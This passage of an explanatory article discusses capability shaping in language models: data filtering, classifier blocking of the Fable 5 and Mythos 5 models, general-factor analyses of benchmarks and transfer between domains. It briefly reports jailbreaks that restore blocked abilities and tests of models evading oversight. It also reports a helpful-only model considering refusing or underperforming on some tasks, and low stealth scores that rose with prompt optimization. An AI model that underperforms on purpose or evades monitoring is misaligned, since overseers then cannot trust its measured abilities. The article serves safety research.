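# Can training make an AI strong in some domains and weak in others?

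## What is a capability profile, and why would anyone want an uneven one?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it to be an assistant that can write, calculate, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. No model does all of these equally well, and the pattern of a model's strengths and weaknesses across domains is its capability profile. Developers usually don't choose this profile. They train a model to be generally useful, then test it to find out what it can do. Some researchers now ask whether developers could choose the profile, for example by building a model that proves theorems like a professional mathematician but has little skill at breaking into computers or manipulating people. Rathi and Radford (2026) call this goal capability shaping in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data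 filtering*.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. The definition should also specify that the model is trying and has been prompted well, because what a model can do may differ a good deal from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be very skilled at deception but never deceive anyone, or readily answer every chemistry question but get most of them wrong.

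### How a model comes by its abilities

Training begins with pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. This happens trillions of times.

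Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token; at one tenth the loss is 2.3, and at certainty it is zero. Researchers usually measure loss on text held back from training. They can measure it separately for each subject, such as medicine or computer code, which makes it a convenient gauge of a capability profile. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The usual estimate, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also uses, is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

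Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Some of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. When a computer can check the result, by running a program against tests or comparing a final answer with the known one, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer can therefore shape a capability profile in two obvious ways, by choosing the text used in pretraining and by choosing the tasks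 that earn reward afterwards.

### Absent, refused or blocked

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, and gets nothing useful. The model may be unable to write one. It may be able to but refuse, because post-training taught it to decline such requests. Or a separate program between the user and the model may have detected the request and blocked it. The user may not be able to tell which of these happened.

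Refusal training and filters restrict a model's outputs but, according to Roland and colleagues, leave the underlying capability intact. A jailbreak, which is a request worded or staged so that the safeguards fail, can bring the capability out again, and so can a little fine-tuning. To find out whether they have removed an ability or only hidden it, Roland and colleagues therefore fine-tune the altered model on about half a million tokens from the missing subject and measure its ability again. The difference is still a matter of degree, because anyone with enough data and compute can teach a model a subject it has never seen. An ability counts as absent when adding it would take a lot of both.

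Developers face the same problem when they test their own models. For much of its testing on biological weapons, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model decline harmful requests, so that a refusal would not be mistaken for ignorance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that even this version showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the tasks, though the company judged that this was not enough to change its conclusions.

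Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example of blocking. Anthropic launched them on June 9, 2026, as one model with identical weights. It released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The difference is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the traffic. For cybersecurity, a detector that takes little compute first screens the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block. When Fable is blocked in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that more than 95% of sessions had no such handover.

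Fable 5 has a very uneven profile if judged by what users get from it. It led nearly every benchmark that Anthropic reported, but at hacking it was only about as good as Opus 4.8. This unevenness comes entirely from restricted access, because Fable has the same abilities as Mythos 5. ExploitBench tests how far a model gets toward taking over the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. With safeguards off, Mythos reached an average of 10.75 of 16 milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

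Later events support this. Anthropic suspended both versions on June 12, after a US export-control directive. It restored them by July 1 with a new classifier that stopped the jailbreak behind the directive in over 99% of cases, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). The jailbreak would not have warranted this response unless the weights already held capabilities it could release. In August the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related handovers by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users found Fable much better at everyday medical questions because the filter had changed.

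Blocking also distorts measurement. Fable 5.1, the September update, scored 5.1 points below its twin Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that the gap arose because the cyber safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic also planned at first to make Fable's answers worse for users trying to build rival frontier models, without telling them, by altering the prompt or nudging the model's internal state. The software developer Willison (2026) objected to these "silent interventions", and within two days of the launch Anthropic had switched to handing such requests to an Opus model. Under the original plan, an outside tester could reasonably have recorded a weakness in AI engineering that the model does not have.

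### Why anyone would want a gap

The most common reason to want an uneven profile is to prevent misuse. Anthropic ran an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defense of rice crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one, and graders thought the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Six teams is a small sample, and the task was benign, but a model that can stand in for scarce expertise can also do so for an attacker. Blocking dangerous requests with classifiers is less secure than leaving the ability out of the model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance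 of getting at the model's unguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The same problem applies to any model whose developer publishes the weights.

A second reason concerns the model's own conduct. If a developer cannot be sure that an AI system has the right goals, it would help if the system were bad at the skills it would need to escape human control, such as hacking, manipulation and evading monitoring. Nick Bostrom gave an early general statement of this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he used the term "stunting" for limiting a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. He was not very hopeful about it, because a system stunted too little might find a way to make itself smarter, and one stunted too much would be useless. Bostrom was thinking mostly of crude, overall limits such as slow hardware or little information. An uneven profile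 is an attempt to avoid this dilemma by limiting only the skills that would help the system escape control and keeping the useful ones at full strength.

Risk assessments already take weaknesses of this sort into account, whether or not anyone intended them. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not significantly raise the risk from misaligned behavior partly because it seemed no better at stealth than earlier models. It did worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on two tests of evading oversight. But it came close to Mythos Preview's score after researchers optimized its prompts or fine-tuned it on successful attempts, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks the capability.

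The right profile also depends on the user, because many abilities are dual-use: the same knowledge can often serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic parts of snake venom. A single profile for everyone has to fail either the vaccine researcher or the public. Roland and colleagues call this the dual-use dilemma. Their ideal would be separately trained models, each with the abilities its users legitimately need, but five profiles would then take five training runs, which few could afford. Blocking provides the same variety from one model at low cost. At the June launch, Anthropic planned a version for selected biologists with the biology safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. That arrangement has lasted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and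 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, the two are still one model, and organizations in biomedicine or security can apply for the less restricted form. So the case for shaping the model itself rests mainly on situations where a filter may fail.

Informed people have opposite expectations about whether shaping can work. One view is that abilities are separable because they come from separate data. A model learns virology from texts about virology, so a developer who leaves those out should get a model that is poor at virology and normal otherwise. Rathi and Radford write that capabilities "directly distill their training corpora", and their experiment, which removed medicine from the training text, suggests the same.

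The other expectation is that abilities depend on a shared core of reasoning, and that a strong enough model will work out much of what it was never taught. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Anthropic's launch announcement reports that Mythos-class models were never explicitly trained to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, yet they beat specialized protein models at it by biological reasoning alone. This result is suggestive but hardly decisive, since the models had presumably learned a lot of other biology in training. The two expectations differ over how much of a dangerous skill is specific knowledge and how much is general reasoning applied to it, and the answer may differ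 between bioweapons and persuasion.

### Measuring a weakness in compute

Experiments on this question need to measure how much weaker a model has become. The forget domain is the subject in which researchers want to weaken the model, and the retain domain covers the subjects in which its ability should stay intact. The natural measure is the loss on text from the forget domain, but raw loss is hard to interpret. *Beyond Data Filtering* gives the example that lowering a model's loss from 10 to 9, where it still does little better than guess, takes far less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2.

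Researchers solve this problem by converting loss into compute. They train several ordinary models of different sizes on the full data and plot each one's loss on the forget domain against the compute used to train it. From that curve they read how much compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss as the altered model. The compute slowdown is the compute used to train the altered model divided by that figure. If the altered model took 10^20 operations and an ordinary model reaches the same loss after 10^18, the slowdown is 100.

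For a worked example, suppose that loss L falls with compute C as a power law with an exponent of −0.05:

L = a × C^(−0.05)

Here a is a constant, which cancels when one loss is divided by another. What remains is that the ratio of the two losses equals the slowdown to the power 0.05. Turned round, and since 1/0.05 is 20, this gives

slowdown = (loss of the altered model / loss of an ordinary model trained with the same compute)^20

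| Loss of the altered model, relative to the ordinary one | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|
| 1.01 times | 1.2 |
| 1.05 times | 2.7 |
| 1.1 times | 6.7 |
| 1.2 times | 38 |
| 1.5 times | about 3,300 |

The compute multiples are so large because loss falls slowly as compute grows. With an exponent of −0.05, ten times the compute lowers loss by only about 11%, so a model whose loss is 1.5 times what it should be is behind by a factor of about 3,300 in compute. In the earlier example, going from 10 to 9 takes about 8 times the compute, and going from 3 to 2 takes about 3,300 times. Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of 7,000 times on medical text for their largest models, which at the same exponent would correspond to a loss only 1.56 times as high.

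The slowdown can make a large difference to ability even if it makes only a small difference to loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models improved by only about 0.022 a year on the company's own measure from 2022 to early 2026. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on that scale and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Few people who used both would call the difference in ability slight, although some of it came from post-training, which pretraining loss does not measure.

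The exact slowdown is less reliable than its order of magnitude, and sometimes even the order of magnitude is unreliable. Had the exponent been −0.1, a loss 1.5 times as high would mean a slowdown of 58 instead of 3,300, so slowdowns from different datasets are not directly comparable. The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) fits a version with a floor below which loss cannot fall. On that curve, a loss 2 to 4% too high is equivalent to wasting 19 to 33% of the compute, while the simple law above would give 33 to 54%. That fit used only six data points to estimate three unknowns. Roland and colleagues report the inverse of the slowdown, which they call a compute ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 is a slowdown of 2. They take their curve from the successive steps of a single ordinary training run. All of these numbers measure how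 well a model predicts text about a subject, not whether it can answer a patient's question, so Rathi and Radford also gave their models medical exams.

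## Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. A model that scores higher than other models on graduate-level science questions will probably also score higher on programming, competition mathematics and general knowledge, even though nobody wrote those tests to measure the same thing. This pattern is the main statistical argument against the idea that a developer could choose a model's strengths and weaknesses, because if all abilities are one ability, the developer can only choose its overall level.

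The tools for measuring the pattern come from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability lay behind people's scores on different mental tests. A general factor, in people or in models, is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Finding one in models' scores does not show that it corresponds to anything inside a model.

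### Principal component analysis

The most common method is principal component analysis. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescale each column to have an average of zero and a variance (a measure of how widely the scores spread) of one. The first component is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights must add up to one. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests.

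Take three tests, and suppose that each pair correlates at 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line and 0 that they have no such relation. Each test has a variance of one, so there are 3 units of variance to share out. No test stands out, so the best weights are equal, which makes each of them 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is then a third of the total of all nine entries in the table of correlations, three of which are 1 (each test with itself) and six of which are 0.8:

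(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

The first component therefore accounts for 2.6 of the 3 units of variance, or 87%, and the other two account for 0.2 each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for a third of the variance.

For k tests that all correlate at r, the same reasoning gives

share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first component's share of the variance depends on both the number of tests and how strongly they correlate. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 67% of the variance in three tests but only 51% in forty. A high share from a few tests is therefore weaker evidence that abilities rise together than the same share from many tests.

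Factor analysis is a closely related method. It assumes that each test score comes from a few hidden factors plus noise specific to that test, and it estimates how strongly each test depends on each factor.

### From three factors to one

The first analysis of this kind found three factors rather than a single general one. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a standard collection of tests, and labeled the factors reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. These labels are loose, since the comprehension factor also included domain knowledge, common sense and some tests of deduction, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out. So an analysis that separates abilities statistically may still not separate the ones a developer wants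 to keep from the ones it wants to remove.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) did find a general factor in a much larger sample. Across 591 models and 12 benchmarks, one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The best-fitting statistical model also had a smaller factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Ilić and Gignac proposed calling the general factor artificial general achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The distinction matters here because a developer can withhold knowledge from a model.

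The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Factor analysis can only find dimensions that the tests cover, and the *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists took decades to assemble tests covering most of human intelligence. Nobody has a comparable set for AI, which may need entirely different tests.

Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this regularity to forecast performance from existing models. They hypothesized that a few underlying dimensions, extractable from ordinary benchmark scores, connect a model's training compute to its more complex abilities. Within a family of models built by the same recipe, compute determines a model's position on those dimensions, and families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Compute is therefore an obvious candidate for what raises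 all the scores together.

### More tests, and the effect of time

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has the broadest collection of scores. Its analysis of benchmark correlations ranks models on each of about 15 benchmarks and compares the rankings. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

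Agreement like this makes a single score useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks on one scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is using models that took several of them, much as an examiner could compare two exams using the students who sat both. Models that do well on harder benchmarks get higher scores. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, although some agreement is guaranteed because those benchmarks went into it. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so the overall score is a poor guide to performance on at least one benchmark.

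Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a 2025 principal component analysis of the index's data, in which the first component explained about half the variance. All the weights were positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics test to 0.30 for graduate-level science questions. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so the analysts filled in each missing score using the five most similar models. This method is reasonable, but it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests would have similar scores on others, which favors a general component.

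The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data, but it is more relevant to capability shaping. It gave high weights to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The post argues that this fits Anthropic's known priorities, since the company concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without a similar investment. If so, developers were already shaping their models' capabilities a little, though such a weak component can't show how far they could go.

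*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used the fewest tests and found the largest first component, which explained 90% of the variance in scores. In people, the first component usually explains 40 to 60%. The paper collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five core tests. These tests cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science.

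Much of that correlation comes from progress over time. Newer models generally do better on every test, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations whatever the cause. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the test. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each test's scores against release date and analyzed only how far each model fell above or below it. The average correlation dropped to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance dropped to 77%. That is still a strong general factor, meaning that models that scored above the trend in one subject tended to do so in the others.

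Krakauer argues that the general factor has since weakened. On a set of four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering. If this held up, it would mean that abilities were becoming less correlated as models improved. But the later group had only four models, and Krakauer says that the data cannot confirm a second factor. Older tests also stop distinguishing between models once all of them score near the top, which lowers correlations without any change in the models.

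His evidence of specialization beneath the general factor needs similar care. After he subtracted the first component from the five test scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. That average is an effect of the arithmetic, so it doesn't show that models gain in one subject at the expense of another. The five tests had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero, and vary equally, have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

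Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate science, at 0.59, and scores in school arithmetic with scores on short programs, at 0.53. This suggests some separation between hard reasoning and routine execution. But the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 among the models up to March 2024 to 0.13 among those of the following six months, so these groupings may reflect what developers were building in a given year as much as how language models work.

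### A general factor and an uneven profile

Models can show a strong general factor even when each one is much better in some domains than in others. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 2, 5 and 8 in drawing. The correlation is 1, and one component explains all the variance, yet every model scores ten times higher in mathematics than in drawing. Correlations describe how models differ from one another, so they can't be used to detect a weakness that all the models share.

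Researchers need a standard outside the models to see weaknesses that the models share. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) used the abilities of a well-educated adult. It took ten domains from an established theory of human cognition and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so a total of 100 would mean matching such an adult in every domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
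| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in storing new memories. Its improvement over the earlier model was also uneven, with gains of six points in mathematics and seven in reasoning but no change in three other domains. The comparison covers only two models from one company, and newer models have overtaken both. The zero for memory has little to do with the choice of training data. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone adds a separate store. Some unevenness therefore comes from how developers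 build models rather than from the data they train them on.

Discussion of how training might make abilities uneven has focused most on the contrast between tasks a computer can check and tasks that need judgment. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models directly on checkable tasks but is hard to apply to the rest. If abilities depend heavily on what developers reward, models should be further ahead in coding than in choosing good research questions, for example.

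The best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, is based almost entirely on tasks whose results can be checked. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, the nonprofit that devised the measure, reports a horizon of under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling about every 131 days since 2023. The estimates depend on which tasks are included, so a steady trend on these tasks may not hold for other kinds. When the same release revised the task set, mostly by adding software and research tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

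*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), covers public models and abilities that bear on AI research, and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments. METR's September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) had already included both a contest to train a small language model quickly, which produces a measurable result, and a set of conceptual arguments.

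The exponential trend continued on checkable tasks. The models did worse on other tasks, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at rating arguments. But the models' judgment had improved. METR described the best newer models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

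This fits the idea that rewards shape a model's profile of abilities, but doesn't establish it. The two kinds of task have no common scale, so nobody can say whether a 16-hour programming job and designing a useful new evaluation are equally hard. Judgment could lag because developers can't easily train it, or because it is harder for any learner. Its improvement could be a by-product of training on mathematics and code, or could come from developers working on judgment directly.

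An AI model's abilities can also be uneven within a single occupation, such as AI research. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own coding agents, describes a "jagged frontier". The agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model.

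### Does every skill follow the same curve?

Anthropic made a much stronger claim in its June 2026 essay on AI systems that do AI research, *When AI builds itself*. It wrote that every capability it could measure "has so far followed the same curve", including the "squishier" ones. The same month, the philosopher Toby Ord disputed the claim that all skills follow one curve. The answer matters a good deal for capability shaping, because if a model is weak in a domain only because that domain is further back on a shared curve, the weakness will disappear by itself as models improve.

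Anthropic bases its case on skills that had seemed to need human judgment. Its model's success rate on the most open-ended programming problems, those without a clear specification, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A judge that knew how the session ended preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's 51% of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Anthropic also argues that AI systems failed for a time at explaining jokes, working out what other people believe and solving linguistic riddles, then learned to do all three, and that taste in research may be another such skill.

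There are good reasons to doubt that this evidence applies to all skills. A Claude model did the judging in both studies. In all 129 moments, the human choice was known to have room for improvement, so the figures measure progress between models but don't show that the models have better judgment than researchers. Anthropic itself reports that models still have large gaps in choosing which goals to pursue, and says this kind of judgment may not come from more compute and data at all.

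The claim is also limited to skills that researchers can measure. A score that lets researchers plot a skill over time usually lets developers train for it too, so the skills with known curves are disproportionately the ones developers have been working to improve. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without such a score to remain hard to establish. But nobody has shown that skills without such a score follow a different curve. On designing evaluations, the change over the past year was in the direction Anthropic would predict.

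However, even if Anthropic were entirely right, the main question would remain open. The company was trying to improve its models at all of these things, so its curves can't show what would have happened to a skill it had chosen not to improve.

### What a shared cause can hide

The same problem affects every correlation in this section. Developers with more money train larger models on more text covering more subjects, and then add more kinds of post-training. These all tend to increase together from one generation to the next, so even two unrelated skills would rise together across models.

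Suppose that a model's skill in mathematics depends only on how much mathematics it learned from, and its skill in virology only on how much virology. Over five generations of models, the training sets grow, which raises both scores by 20 points each time. Each model also does slightly better or worse in each subject for unrelated reasons.

| Model generation | Shared trend | Mathematics | Virology |
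|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 27 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 44 | 50 |
| 4 | 70 | 67 | 60 |
| 5 | 90 | 96 | 95 |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.96, and the first principal component would explain 98% of the variance. Yet the skills are independent by construction. After we remove the shared trend, the correlation between the residuals is exactly zero. If the developer retrained the fifth model without any virology, its virology score would collapse but its mathematics score would still be 96.

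The same table also fits the opposite explanation. Perhaps larger models have more of a single underlying ability, which both tests measure with a little noise. If so, a model trained without the virology texts might lack only some vocabulary. Epoch AI calls these two possibilities the "contingent" world and the "deep" world. In the deep world, anything that makes a model better makes it better at everything. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and models improve at many things at once because customers want many abilities and developers pay for them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

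AI history has examples of each. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict fairly unselected web text and beat specialized systems at a range of language tasks. Epoch's post cites the heavy spending on specialized training data as possible evidence for the contingent world, since developers would have less reason to pay for it if every skill improved along with the others. It adds that this evidence is inconclusive, because training on specialized tasks might improve other skills too.

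The general factor remains after Krakauer corrects for release date, which removes one shared cause. This counts against the simplest version of the objection but not the rest, because two models released in the same month can differ enormously in size and in the breadth of their data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters explained about 25% of the variation in their general factor. Most of the variation is left unexplained, but parameter count is a crude measure of everything a larger budget buys.

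Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, suggested a middle possibility, that tests might correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, none of them general. If two tests each add up ten independent small skills of equal weight, and eight of those skills are the same, the tests will correlate at 0.8. Three such tests would produce the 87% component from the worked example without any general ability. A developer who removed a small skill that only one test uses would then lower the model's score on that test alone, but removing one of the eight shared skills would lower its scores on all of them. Mathematics and virology presumably both require reading carefully and following an argument, while presumably only virology requires knowing how a particular virus enters a cell.

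Comparing more finished models in the same way will not settle which of these accounts is right, because nearly all models learned from overlapping collections of internet text that touched on every subject in the tests. Scores that rise together may not depend on each other. Households with higher incomes spend more on both food and holidays, for example, but a family can give up its holidays without eating less. To learn whether a model can lack knowledge of virology without getting worse at other subjects, researchers have to vary only the virology training and see which other scores change.

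## Does training in one domain raise ability in others?

Researchers test whether one ability depends on another by training copies of a model on one subject and testing them on others. Transfer is the change in ability in one domain caused by training in another. Transfer can be negative, and researchers call it forgetting when a model gets worse at something it used to do well.

Computer code was an early test. Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, pretrained small models with and without code. Compared with text alone, adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. Coding scores rose twelvefold. Adding a lot more code to a model already trained on general material seems to help other subjects less. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models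 at Scale*, examined Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that were further pretrained on code or mathematics. Gains in the specialty rarely carried over to other subjects, and the specialized models lost some of the general models' knowledge.

Most newer experiments concern post-training, and most of them start from mathematics.

### How far do gains in mathematics spread?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The base model has 14 billion parameters and had no post-training. One copy learned through supervised fine-tuning, in which it practiced predicting, token by token, solutions that a larger model had written. The other copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. Both copies then took twelve tests in three groups: mathematics,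 "other reasoning" (coding, graduate science, planning and medical exams) and "non-reasoning" (tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage).

| Average score (%) | Before training | After worked examples | After training by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

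(The paper prints 60.0 in place of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

To compare models that gained different amounts in mathematics, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the score before training. They average these relative gains within each group, then divide by the average for mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

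A positive index means the other group improved along with mathematics, and a negative one means it got worse. The reward-trained copy gained 175.9% in mathematics and 51.6% on the non-reasoning tests, so its index for those tests is 29.3. The copy that learned from worked examples had an index of −41.2.

The index is easily distorted because a low starting score inflates the relative gain. The reward-trained copy's planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and this test accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gain in other reasoning. Applying the formula to the published scores gives other-reasoning indexes of 84 for reward training and 86 for training on worked examples (the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6). Without the planning test, they would be 15 and about zero. The scores themselves are more informative. In coding, for example, the reward-trained copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the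 copy trained on worked examples fell to 21.9%.

Huan and colleagues also surveyed existing models, and their full table of indices lists fifteen. All nine models trained on worked examples had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, from −3 to −166. Five of the six reward-trained models had a positive index, and the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an index of −6.8. Huan and colleagues conclude that most models good at mathematics fail to carry their gains to other domains. This conclusion fits the non-reasoning tests better than the other reasoning tests, where fourteen of the fifteen models improved.

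Some of the losses probably reflect bad habits picked up in training rather than lost ability. In one non-reasoning test, models must tell factual statements from invented ones. After learning from worked examples, the model's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, far below what it would get by guessing. Presumably it had stopped answering in a form the grader could read. When asked to write a resignation email, the same trained model filled its response with words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation.

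### Is reward really better than worked examples?

In 2025 many researchers summed up results like these as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and RL is reinforcement learning. Work from 2026 suggests that the comparison understated how well SFT generalizes.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the weak transfer by training the same 14-billion-parameter model once on each of about 20,000 worked solutions. They then continued until it had trained on each solution eight times. Scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting point. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate science from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. All the training data was mathematics, so the model can't have relearned instruction following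 from examples. The early drop must have been at least partly a temporary failure to use an ability it still had. The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, identified a different imbalance. Reinforcement learning had given the model eight attempts at each problem to learn from, while fine-tuning had given it one solution. When they supplied as many written solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, fine-tuning on mathematics improved general reasoning about as much as reinforcement learning did, and with the best mixture of solutions it improved it more. The text a model learns from therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm, although reward also contributed to the best result, because nine-tenths of that mixture came from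 a model that had already been trained by reward.

Researchers still disagree about whether worked examples teach transferable reasoning or only its surface form. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, treats this as a central question.

Hou and colleagues also looked at why more solutions helped. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and the trained models used these to solve more questions outside mathematics. This suggests that what transfers is often a method.

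### Method against topic

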